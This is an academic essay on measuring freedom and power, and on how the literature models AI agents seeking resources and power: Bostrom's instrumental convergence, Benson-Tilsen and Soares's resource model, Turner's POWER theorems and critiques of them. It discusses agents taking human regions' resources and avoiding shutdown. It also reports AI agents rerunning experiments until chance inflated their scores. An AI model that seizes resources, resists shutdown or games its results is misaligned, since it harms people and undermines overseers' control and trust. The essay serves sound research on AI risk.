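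Foster applies the same idea to sets of options. He says that set A offers at least as much "effective freedom" as set B if, whatever preferences a person might turn out to have, the best option in A is at least as good as the best in B.

In his example, Kamala loves Bollywood films. On some nights she wants dancing and no fights, and on others she wants fights and no dancing. Four films, w, x, y and z, run from the one with the best dancing to the one with the best fights, so she ranks them in opposite orders on the two kinds of night. No film is better than another on both kinds of night, but some sets of films are better than others on both. She is better off with {w, z} than with {x, y} on either kind of night, because w is the best film for a dancing night and z is the best for a fighting night. Sets can therefore be easier to rank than the options in them.

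Sen proposed a stricter version of this rule, in which a single option in A has to be at least as good as everything in B for every possible preference. He had in mind people who must choose before they know what they will want. If Kamala had to buy her ticket a week in advance, she couldn't match the film to her mood, and {w, z} would no longer be clearly better.

Foster's rule is the same as inclusion if we allow every possible preference, and the same as the economists' standard rule if we allow only one. Its rankings therefore depend on which preferences we allow. If people care about how they travel but not about paint, the rule ranks the car and the train above the three cars. If we also allow even one preference for white cars over everything else, it leaves the two sets unranked.

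### Adding up over future tastes

One eccentric preference would matter less if we could weigh it against the others. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, provided the mathematics for this. He considered someone who chooses a set now and will choose one option from it later. She never prefers a smaller set to a larger one that contains it, and she may prefer two sets combined to either of them alone. If she had one fixed taste and valued each set only by its best option, she couldn't prefer the combined set to both, because its best option is already in one of them.

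Kreps assumed that she can rank every pair of sets. He added a further condition, that if adding B to A gives her nothing extra, then adding B to any larger set that contains A gives her nothing extra either. For example, if having a bicycle as well as a car is of no use to her, it is still of no use when she can also take the train. He proved that she then ranks sets as if she were using the formula

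V(A) = Σₛ max U(x, s).

Here, s is a taste she might have in the future, and U(x, s) is the value of option x if she has that taste. For each taste, she finds the highest value that any option in A would give her, then adds these values across all tastes. POWER, a measure used in AI research, has a similar form, with an agent's possible goals in place of tastes.

Suppose that our traveller is equally likely to want a car or a train tomorrow. Getting what she wants is worth 1, and getting the other is worth 0. We can multiply each value by its probability of 0.5:

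| Set | If she wants a car | If she wants a train | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One car | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The train | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three cars | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One car and the train | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each option is worth 0.5 alone, but the pair is worth 1. Two more cars add nothing, because no taste she might have would make them better than the car she already has. If she had a small chance of caring about the paint, they would add a little. Kreps's formula therefore explains why variety matters more than number. It also answers Foster's question: options she never chooses can be worth having because she didn't know in advance that she wouldn't choose them.

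We infer the tastes in the formula from how she ranks sets, and different tastes can fit the same ranking. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that representations like Kreps's can't separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about how likely they are. In the table, the train contributes 0.5 because she has a one in two chance of wanting it and would gain 1. A one in four chance of gaining 2 would also contribute 0.5, so we can't tell from her choices among sets which is correct. The difference matters when comparing her with other people, because a traveller who would gain 2 from the train would lose more if it stopped running on a day when she wanted it.

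The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 to measure freedom with explicit probabilities. He thought the concept would have no practical use unless it ranked every pair of sets. Foster shows that counting options is a special case of this approach, in which every order of preference is equally likely and an option's value is the number of options it equals or beats, including itself. With four options, any single option is worth 2.5 on average, any two are worth 3.33 and any three 3.75. Pattanaik and Xu's ranking therefore suits someone who has no idea what she will want. For the cars and the train, she would have to think the train as likely to rank between two of the cars as above or below all three, and hardly anyone is that uncertain.

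Under Kreps's approach, an option has no value to a person who is certain she will never want it. If Jill were sure that she would always prefer engineering, she would lose nothing if every other career were closed to her, just as on the standard view. Likewise, if the person who is fasting is certain that she will not eat, the food within her reach adds nothing to the value of her set, although Sen relied on that food to distinguish her from someone who is starving. Anyone who agrees with Sen has to give some value to the choice itself.

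Like measures of satisfaction, the approach can also miss disadvantages that people have adapted to. A woman who has learned not to hope for a career may see no chance that she will ever want one, so on her own probabilities she loses nothing if employers refuse to hire women. We could instead use the tastes she might reasonably have had in better circumstances, but then someone has to decide which tastes are reasonable and how likely each is, which is as much a matter of judgement as choosing weights for a list of capabilities.

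## When is an AI agent's power counted in resources?

Measuring an agent's power by its resources avoids the need to rank sets of options. Early writers on dangerous AI took this approach. They asked whether advanced AI agents would collect energy, money and computers, and usually assumed that an agent with more of these would be more powerful.

### Early arguments about acquiring resources

In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would have "basic AI drives". Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, explain these drives with the example of a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could make more with more metal and machinery, so it would have an incentive to acquire both. It would also have an incentive to stop anyone from destroying it or changing its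 goal, since either would probably mean fewer paperclips.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into a general thesis in 2012. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that a very intelligent system would share human values. But he thought we could still predict some of what it would do, because resources help with so many final goals. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* quotes his example of a superintelligence (a system far more intelligent than any person) whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Bostrom thought that in many situations it would have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats to itself.

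Omohundro and Bostrom stated the idea years before companies began selling AI agents. They reasoned about very capable, rational agents, using examples like these rather than a mathematical model.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares supplied an early, deliberately simple model. Their universe consists of n regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources assigned to a region determine which actions the agent can take there, and those actions may use up, preserve or produce resources. Technology also counts as a resource, since a steelworks makes new actions possible just as a supply of coal does. The agent can always do nothing.

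When the agent stops, its utility is the sum

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. It follows whichever feasible plan makes this sum largest.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to know whether such an agent would leave a region alone if nothing that happened there affected its utility. People might live in that region. They defined a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in the region that preserves all the resources it relies on and also produces some new ones. They then proved three results:

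- If the agent has an optimal plan that leaves it free to take a cheap lunch in the region, at least one optimal plan takes resources from there.
- If those resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes some.
- The same is true when the region does affect the agent's utility, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the difference between the best and worst states of the region. If that difference is 5 and the gain is 8, the agent takes resources.

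The proofs are short. A plan that leaves the region alone is not optimal, because the agent could have collected the resources there without giving anything up and used them to do better elsewhere.

Their main example is the "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are two regions of four bits, all 0, and the agent starts with no energy. Its utility is the number of 1s in the first region. If it left the second region alone, it would have to burn two bits in the first to change the other two, and its utility would be 2. It can reach 4 only by destroying the second region, burning all four bits there to get the energy to change all four in the first.

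An agent whose utility also depended on the second region might not treat it any better. If it valued 1s there too, it would burn each bit in the region or change it to 1, with perhaps one exception. People who lived there and preferred a mixture of 0s and 1s would lose that mixture.

The general results are weaker than this example suggests. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that rational agents will tend to seize "all available resources", but their theorems show only that the agent takes some. In the Bit Universe it takes nearly everything because each additional 1 increases its utility. Suppose its utility were 1 if the first region contained at least one 1, and 0 otherwise. It would need to burn only one bit. It would have no reason to burn the others, but also no reason to spare them, because it would lose nothing by burning them.

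The model also assumes that the agent always finds the best plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit is close to assuming that it knows everything. They say the model can't show when a real system, with limited knowledge and computing power, would start to behave like this. The agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model represents threats to the agent's survival only crudely. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that the model's result gives only limited support to Bostrom's thesis, because the result depends on separate regions and particular rules for producing resources, while the thesis is about a wide range of situations.

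### Primary goods and extreme wealth

Sharadin compares Bostrom's reasoning with Rawls's argument for primary goods and with one of Kant's arguments. Kant held that we all have a reason to want a world in which people sometimes help each other, because anyone may need help, whatever their goals. Sharadin observes that philosophers have usually drawn reassuring conclusions from such arguments, while Bostrom drew a frightening one.

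Part of the explanation is that Rawls's people are choosing rules for dividing goods among themselves, and each has to live with the result, whereas Bostrom's argument doesn't require an AI agent to share. Rawls also eventually based his list of goods on an ideal of the citizen. The claim about AI can't rest on such an ideal, because an AI agent's goals could be anything, so it has to rest on what is in fact useful for most goals.

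Sharadin doubts that this support is strong enough. Resources are normally said to promote a goal if they make the agent more likely to achieve it, but whether they do depends on what we compare them with. We can't compare every action with doing nothing. Suppose a university will hire an applicant unless he contacts it again. Doing nothing is then his best way to get the job, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative.

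A comparison can be true and still tell us very little. A man called Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. That is no reason to fear Brett unless he is likely to have only those two choices.

In the same way, acquiring an extreme amount of resources promotes almost any goal better than acquiring none. But agents will rarely have to choose between the two, and Sharadin suggests that we could ensure this by giving each agent a basic income. He rejects the more worrying claim that extreme resources promote almost any goal better than moderate ones. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million, and someone whose goal is to be middle class would do worse with the million.

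A defender of Bostrom could answer that spare resources protect a plan against bad luck. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) describe two people taking a bus to the airport, only one of whom can afford a taxi if the bus breaks down. Similarly, if the corner shop had run out of gum, a customer with $50 could take a taxi to another shop. These examples show that having a little more than the minimum is often useful. They give much less reason to think that an agent with a modest goal would want a million dollars, because each further dollar protects it against a less likely accident. Getting the million would also take time and might make enemies.

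Some goals have no such limit. An agent trying to make as many paperclips as possible could always use more metal. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown most goals to be like this, and that Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without assuming anything about the agent's goals. This is a strong objection to the general thesis, because it blocks the inference from "useful for almost any goal" to "useful without limit". It is less reassuring about particular systems, since a company that told an agent to earn as much money as possible would be giving it such a goal.

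### What a resource count takes for granted

Counting an agent's resources is a good guide to what it can achieve only if it can exchange what it has for what it needs. Sharadin notes that energy seems useful for any goal because its owner can sell the surplus and buy something else. But selling requires a buyer, and an agent with a thousand hours of computing time and no connection to the outside world can't trade any of it for a laboratory.

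The holder also has to be able to use the resource. Levinstein and Rushing point out that a car is much more useful for getting to work on time if you know how to drive. They add that money is useful for many goals but not especially for becoming a Catholic monk. Tarsney thinks that resources such as money and energy can increase an agent's power, but accepts that treating them as useful for every end "involves quite a bit of idealization".

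Finally, the agent must not lose more by getting the resource than it gains from having it. Suppose an agent has ten hours to finish a job that takes eight hours on one computer, and it could use three of those ten hours to get access to a second computer. If the two computers can share the work, the remaining seven hours are more than enough. If they can't, the agent will miss its deadline despite having a second computer.

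Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of the ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe, prove what remains true when there are no such costs. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent, and Π₂ a larger set that contains all of them. If the old plans are worth as much as before, then

V*(Π₂) ≥ V*(Π₁),

where V* is the best expected value that the agent could attain with any plan in the set. The agent could always ignore the new plans, so they can't lower this value. They may not raise it either, and the agent may not use them well. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that acquiring resources in practice takes time, changes the environment and can provoke other people to respond, so it is rarely a free addition of this kind.

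Benson-Tilsen and Soares define their model in a way that excludes most of these drawbacks. Their example of a "cheap lunch" is solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. But their formal definition requires the agent to still have everything it started with after every step, so an agent that spent energy on solar panels and had to wait for the return would not meet it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares do discuss what an agent gives up to acquire resources when they answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who suggested that powerful AI systems would leave people alone because there are so many resources elsewhere. They reply that an agent could take both. To show that it would spare the Earth, we would have to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth's resources. They find this implausible, since an average square metre of land receives around 10 million joules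 of sunlight a day and carries around 100 million joules of chemical energy in living things. They apply the same reasoning to trade, which their agent would choose over force only when trading gained it more. This is a reasonable answer if the agent is too powerful for people to resist, but a weaker agent could lose more to human resistance than to anything else.

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the philosopher Peter Morriss called it the "vehicle fallacy" to equate power with the things that give someone power. Someone who owns a car but can't drive doesn't have the power to go anywhere in it. This mistake is close to what Sen called fetishism. But the political scientist Keith Dowding has defended counting resources as a way to estimate power. An investigator can check an agent's bank balance or electricity use, but can't observe everything it might do. A resource count used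 this way is a proxy, like the limit on alcohol in a driver's blood, and we can ask how accurate it is.

Besides helping to estimate what an agent could achieve, counting its resources shows how much control it has over things other people need. Levinstein and Rushing define "resource control power" as the ability to allocate or withhold resources that are valuable to humanity, including other people's work. They distinguish this from being well placed to achieve one's own goals. The President of the United States has more control over resources than anyone else, but holding the office would hinder someone who wanted to play professional baseball. If an AI system controlled all the iron on Earth, people would have to ask the system for iron or do without, even if the system had no use for it. Levinstein and Rushing think that resource control power matters most for human survival, and that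 it is unclear whether advanced AI systems would seek it.

### Equal budgets, unequal results

Researchers can test how well resources predict achievement by giving different AI agents the same budget. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe such an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips AI models usually run on) to each of two agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to invent a method of training language models that would beat a strong existing method. The researchers compared the results with a recent method devised by people that neither model had seen.

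After the researchers adjusted for the extra time its method needed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, so the researchers had to discount part of what the agents reported.

The two allowances were equal, but agents with equal allowances can spend different amounts. The results are also weak evidence of a large difference, because there was only one task, both agents did badly on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have made its small gain by copying earlier methods.

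Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a larger comparison of 153 runs by 18 models. Every run had eight GPUs of the same type and no internet access. The agents had to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible, starting from a method that took 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. The table gives the best result for four of the models, first after 24 hours and then at the end of a longer run. The third column shows how much of the 690-step gap to the human record each had closed after 24 hours.

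| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Gap closed | Final steps | Length of run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 41% | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 36% | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 19% | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 7% | 3,232 | 3.7 days |

Given the same hardware for 24 hours, Fable 5 removed more than five times as many steps as Muse Spark 1.1. According to Prime Intellect, almost all the models found similar ideas, and the difference lay in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky trial, or treated a crash caused by their own error as proof that the idea was bad. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried rejected ideas after other parts of the method had changed.

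Luck partly affected these figures. Prime Intellect warns that results vary a lot between attempts, and it usually made at least three attempts with each model and continued the most promising one. The models also used different agent software. Their budgets were not entirely equal, because they counted the eight GPUs that ran the experiments but not the computing power needed to run the models themselves, which may be far greater for some models than for others. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of written output.

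Whether two budgets are equal can also depend on whose budgets they are. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to make a program run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Both groups had the same amount of time, but the Fable 5 group had more resources because its tool was better. When Fable 5 works alone, the same advantage is part of the agent, so counting its GPUs doesn't capture it.

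In Prime Intellect's longer runs, Opus 5 removed another 125 steps in just under two more days, so extra time on the same hardware helped that model a good deal. Muse Spark 1.1 removed only eight more steps in nearly three more days. A resource-based estimate of the kind Dowding defends could therefore work quite well for one agent whose resources change, but badly for comparing two different agents with the same resources.

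## How is power measured as attainable value across goals?

One way to measure an agent's power is to choose a goal, work out how well the agent could do at it from its present position, repeat this for many other goals, and average the results. This is more direct than counting the agent's GPUs, which doesn't show how much it could achieve with them, and it doesn't assume that the agent has any particular goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) turned this idea into a formula for a quantity called POWER.

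### Building the formula

Turner and colleagues model the world as a finite set of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and receives the reward R(s) for its current state. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. V*_R(s) is the total reward, discounted by γ as before, that the agent can expect by starting in state s and following the best policy for R. The formula therefore assumes a perfectly skilled agent.

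V*_R(s) covers only one goal. To cover many, we choose a probability distribution over reward functions and average V*_R(s) over it. In the simplest distribution, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

This average needs two corrections. It includes R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer influence, so Turner and colleagues subtract it. The average can also grow without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent that received a reward of 1 at every future step would have a total of

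γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ),

which is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ brings either total back to 1. With both corrections, the formula is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)].

The result is the average reward per step that the agent could obtain in future, with earlier steps counting for more.

Suppose a robot is in a hallway with doors to k rooms, and whichever door it goes through locks behind it for good. It enters the room with the highest reward, M, and receives M at every later step. Its future total is therefore Mγ/(1 − γ), and its POWER is the average value of M. If we scatter k random numbers along the line from 0 to 1, they divide it into k + 1 gaps with the same average length. The largest number is therefore on average 1/(k + 1) below 1, and POWER is

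k/(k + 1).

This is 0.5 for one room, 0.67 for two, 0.75 for three and 0.91 for ten. Each extra room adds less than the one before. The second adds 0.17, but the tenth adds less than 0.01.

With only one door, the robot has no choice, but its POWER is still 0.5 because the room behind the door is worth 0.5 on average. Adding 1 to every reward would raise POWER by 1 in every state without giving the robot more control, so we can learn about control only from differences in POWER.

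POWER also depends on what the agent can do in the states it can reach. In another example from the paper, one agent can stay in either of two states, while a second can stay in one of them but has to leave the other as soon as it arrives. With γ at 0.9, the first agent's POWER is 0.67 and the second's is 0.59, although both can reach two states.

The formula has the same shape as Kreps's formula for someone unsure of her future tastes, with goals in place of tastes.

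### More options, for most goals

The POWER of a state depends on which distribution of rewards we use. If we are certain that a robot gets a reward only while it is off, being off has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues nevertheless proved that, for every distribution with bounded rewards, states with more options have more POWER for "most" reward functions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a simplified version of the theorem that makes it easier to see what "most" means.

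Suppose one robot is permanently off, and another is on and standing in a lobby, where it can stay or move to a workshop and stay there. The three states (off, in the lobby and in the workshop) are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order, so there are six ways to assign the values. The robot that is off can only obtain the value of being off, while the other can obtain the value of whichever room is better.

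| Value of off | Value of lobby | Value of workshop | POWER when off | POWER in the lobby |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The robot in the lobby has more POWER in four of the six cases. Moving from one row to another is a relabelling, which reassigns the same values among the states. If the office had ten rooms and every state had a different value, the robot in the lobby would have more POWER in ten of eleven relabellings.

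In the general theorem, an option records how often the agent would visit each state under a given policy, with later visits counting for less. State s has at least as many options as state s′ if swapping the names of some states turns every option in s′ into an option in s. For example, swapping "off" and "lobby" turns "stay off for ever" into "stay in the lobby for ever", which the robot in the lobby can do. When this condition holds, at least as many relabellings give s more POWER than s′ as give it less, so "most" can mean as little as half.

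A companion theorem concerns an agent choosing between two actions that lead into separate regions, each reachable only through that action. If one region offers at least as many options as the other, entering it is optimal under at least as many relabellings as entering the other.

Turner and colleagues apply a related result to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that it cannot leave. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other states. So for most reward functions, a player maximizing long-run average reward should avoid the ghosts, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's score.

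An action that leads to more POWER isn't always the better choice. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 0.75 and another to a state with 0.67, but the second is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. This can happen if the route with more POWER is a detour. Suppose a very patient robot can go straight to a corridor that leads to rooms Y and Z, or go first to room X, where it can stay or continue to the corridor. Going to X keeps all three rooms available, but it is the right choice only if X is the best room. Two times out of three, Y or Z is the best, and the robot does better by going straight to the corridor.

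Energy, money and computers also don't appear in the theorems. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### Dreamland

Thorstad argues that the theorems depend too much on how we divide the world into states. Suppose designers replace a robot's single off state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The robot can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it can only carry out harmless internal processes there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the robot could do in the office. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

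With independent random rewards, a robot has a POWER of 0.5 when it is off and 0.67 when it is in the lobby. In a Dreamland with ten states its POWER is 0.91, and in one with a hundred it is 0.99. Yet a robot in the larger Dreamland can only choose among a hundred ways to count sheep, which seems to make it hardly more powerful than one that is off.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger by giving every agent a Dreamland to retire to. Or defenders could say that a sophisticated agent would see that everything in Dreamland is much the same. But then they can't argue that agents will avoid being switched off because being off is only one state among many, since that argument also relied on counting states.

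It seems right that a sophisticated agent would see through Dreamland. The formula for POWER can allow for this because it doesn't require states to have independent rewards. If all states in Dreamland always have the same reward, the best of them is worth 0.5 on average, however many there are.

This doesn't justify the theorem's claim about "most" reward functions, because relabelling treats all states as interchangeable. Suppose a distribution gives all the ways of counting sheep the same reward. Some relabellings give them different rewards and make some of them share a reward with the workshop. The theorem gives these relabellings the same weight as the original, though we have no reason to believe them. As with the grey and white cars, we have to judge which differences matter before we count.

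### Good positions and power over people

People who worry about AI agents seeking power usually mean power over people. POWER, by contrast, measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Thorstad points out that an agent that wants to save the whales or benefit humanity also has a reason to get into a good position. Predicting a catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

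Thorstad questions the argument that an agent has to disempower people to keep its options open because they could otherwise switch it off. Getting rid of people might also close off options, Thorstad says, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. An agent that values keeping its options open also need not value this enough to cause a catastrophe for it.

He also argues that something can help with many goals without being worth pursuing by any means necessary. He has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This is a good reply to informal arguments that treat each goal separately. It has less force against the theorems, because a reward function is meant to include everything the agent cares about. If the agent dislikes robbing people, states where it robs them already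 have a low reward.

Thorstad's objection to relabelling applies more directly to the theorems. An agent acts on the values it has, not on a relabelled version of them. Thorstad imagines choosing whether to help an old woman cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and gives these outcomes values of 1, −100, −150 and −500. If these values are reassigned among the outcomes in every possible way, a crime comes out best in three-quarters of the cases. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that proportion without making him more likely to commit one.

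The same may be true of an agent whose training has given it reasonably good values. We would learn more from relabelling if we had no idea what an agent had learned to want. Turner and colleagues offered their result for the case where we have no prior information, and noted that designers usually try to specify good reward functions.

Turner later became much more critical of the theorems. In the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) argued that they show how much is at stake in aligning AI with human interests. A year later, Turner added a note to an earlier blog post about them, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. Developers use rewards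 to adjust an agent's behaviour, but the trained agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward.

The note adds that a follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, treats rewards more realistically. In it, Turner and Tadepalli no longer assume that the agent is optimal. They consider any decision-making method that people can redirect towards different outcomes by changing its settings, and find that such methods also tend to seek power under most settings. This answers the complaint that no real agent is optimal. But the result is still about most settings, so Thorstad can still ask whether the settings developers choose are typical.

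### Four ways to compare positions

Tarsney wanted results that don't require an agent to add up rewards over time. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. It cares only about the outcome and maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. At any point in the tree, each plan still open to the agent gives it a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the outcomes. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

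To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney imagines drawing its utility function at random. He assumes only that the draw favours no outcome over another, rules out no region of possible utility functions, and has no chance of producing an agent that is indifferent between all the outcomes. He then asks which of two positions, A or B, such an agent would choose.

| Relation | A gives more power than B if | A randomly drawn agent |
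|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | is more likely to choose A than B |
| Interiority | from any lottery in B, A lets the agent shift a little probability between any two outcomes | is certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after we swap the names of some outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after we swap the names of some outcomes | is more likely to choose A than B |

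If A includes every lottery in B, the agent does at least as well by choosing A. Some agents will prefer one of A's extra lotteries, and the rest are indifferent and choose at random. If one agent in ten prefers an extra lottery, 55 per cent of agents choose A, made up of that tenth and half of the others.

If B lies in the interior of A, an agent is certain to do better with A than with B, because every agent likes some outcome more than another. A lets it take its favorite lottery in B and shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

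Renaming the outcomes lets us compare positions that lead to different things, but it weakens the results. Tarsney shows this with an example that has three outcomes, x, y and z. Position B offers only one lottery, with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) for x, y and z. Position A offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the names of x and y, B's lottery becomes the first of A's, so A gives more power under permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers x to y chooses B, and an agent that prefers y to x chooses A, so a randomly drawn agent is equally likely to choose either.

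Permuted interiority makes A the more likely choice but not a certain one. For example, if x is likely in every lottery in A and y is likely in every lottery in B, an agent that cares only about y will choose B, even if A offers a much wider range.

### Is it trivial that power is useful?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends effectively and without cost, then it is useful to have, but in that sense so are free birthday candles and a free ability to dance the Macarena. This kind of usefulness doesn't show that intelligent machines will seek power, just as it doesn't show that they will collect candles or dance.

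Tarsney accepts that his results for inclusion and interiority are mathematically simple, but he gives two reasons to think they matter. One is that an agent may accept a loss or a risk to gain power. Suppose the best lottery in B has an expected utility of 0.6 and the best in A has 0.8. If trying to reach A carries some risk of ending up with a utility of 0, the agent will still try as long as that risk is below 25 per cent. With interiority, every agent Tarsney considers would take some risk, though possibly a tiny one, to get from B to A.

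The other reason is that the results cover more specific goals. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, and it could usually have had roughly the same one by surviving and doing nothing. Surviving therefore keeps that option and normally adds others. Free information also normally adds options without removing any, since an agent can always ignore it.

This partly answers Gallow by showing that the results have consequences. But gaining the ability to dance without giving anything up also adds lotteries and removes none, so inclusion ranks it as a gain in power too. Tarsney's results don't measure how much an agent would give up for survival or for dancing, which is what matters. He also admits that agents will rarely, if ever, face a choice that either inclusion or interiority can rank, because most actions close off some possibilities that others leave open.

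Gallow thinks the important question is whether agents will pursue power, not whether they would benefit from having it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take time he values more and he would probably fail.

He therefore studied the choices of an agent with randomly selected desires, and did find a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later. In one example, an agent is offered one prize a day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With five prizes and independent random desires, the first prize has a one in five chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent waits four times out of five.

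This bias towards having more choices is different from a bias towards survival, and can also put the agent's life at risk. In another example, the agent can end the game and stay alive for certain, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many plans begin by playing, but only one takes the safe option immediately. Gallow assumes that an agent might care about any difference between the resulting histories, so most random desires favour playing at least once.

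### Why no complete ranking works

Inclusion can't rank the two choices in the roulette example, because each can lead to histories that the other rules out. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking, such as one that fills these gaps by giving every position a number, can predict the choices of randomly drawn agents in every case if we assume only that their utilities satisfy his three conditions.

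His proof compares two positions, which we can call Veto and Boost. With three outcomes, Veto lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other two with a probability of 0.5 each. Boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 0.6, leaving the other two with 0.2 each.

An agent that is satisfied by two of the three outcomes, and gives each of them a utility of 1, can use Veto to rule out the third and be certain of satisfaction. With Boost, it would have a 0.6 chance of one satisfying outcome and a 0.2 chance of the other, or 0.8 in all. An agent that is satisfied by only one outcome has a 0.5 chance of getting it with Veto and a 0.6 chance with Boost.

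| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Satisfied by two outcomes | 1 | 0.8 |
| Satisfied by only one | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Nearly all agents in one population might be very close to the first kind, and nearly all in another very close to the second. Both populations can satisfy Tarsney's conditions, since neither has to favour any particular outcome or rule anything out completely. Agents from the first population almost always choose Veto, and agents from the second almost always choose Boost. A complete ranking has to put Veto above Boost, below it, or level with it, and each of these gives a wrong prediction for at least one population.

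Tarsney considers a natural candidate for a complete ranking, which averages the highest probability the agent could give each event, where an event is any set of outcomes. If we leave out the certain and impossible events, Veto can give any single outcome a probability of 0.5 and any pair a probability of 1, for an average of 0.75. Boost can give them 0.6 and 0.8, for an average of 0.7. This measure ranks Veto higher, but an agent satisfied by only one outcome would still choose Boost.

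POWER avoids the theorem because it uses a particular distribution of goals. We can apply the same idea to Tarsney's example by averaging the best expected utility over many agents. If the three utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the average is 0.625 for Veto and 0.6 for Boost. But which option has the higher average depends on the distribution. In a population of the two kinds of agent in the table, Boost does if more than two-thirds of the agents are satisfied by only one outcome.

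Even when we know the distribution, the option with the higher average may not be the one most agents would choose. If 60 per cent of the population are satisfied by only one outcome, most agents choose Boost. Veto still has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.68, because the agents that prefer Veto gain more by choosing it than the others gain by choosing Boost.

Tarsney explains the result by saying that different agents want different kinds of power. An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to prevent the few outcomes it would hate, while one that is hard to please wants to make a rare good outcome more likely. If we don't know which kind of agent we have, we can rank only some positions, much as Sen ranked one life above another only when all reasonable weightings agreed.

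### Near-absolute power

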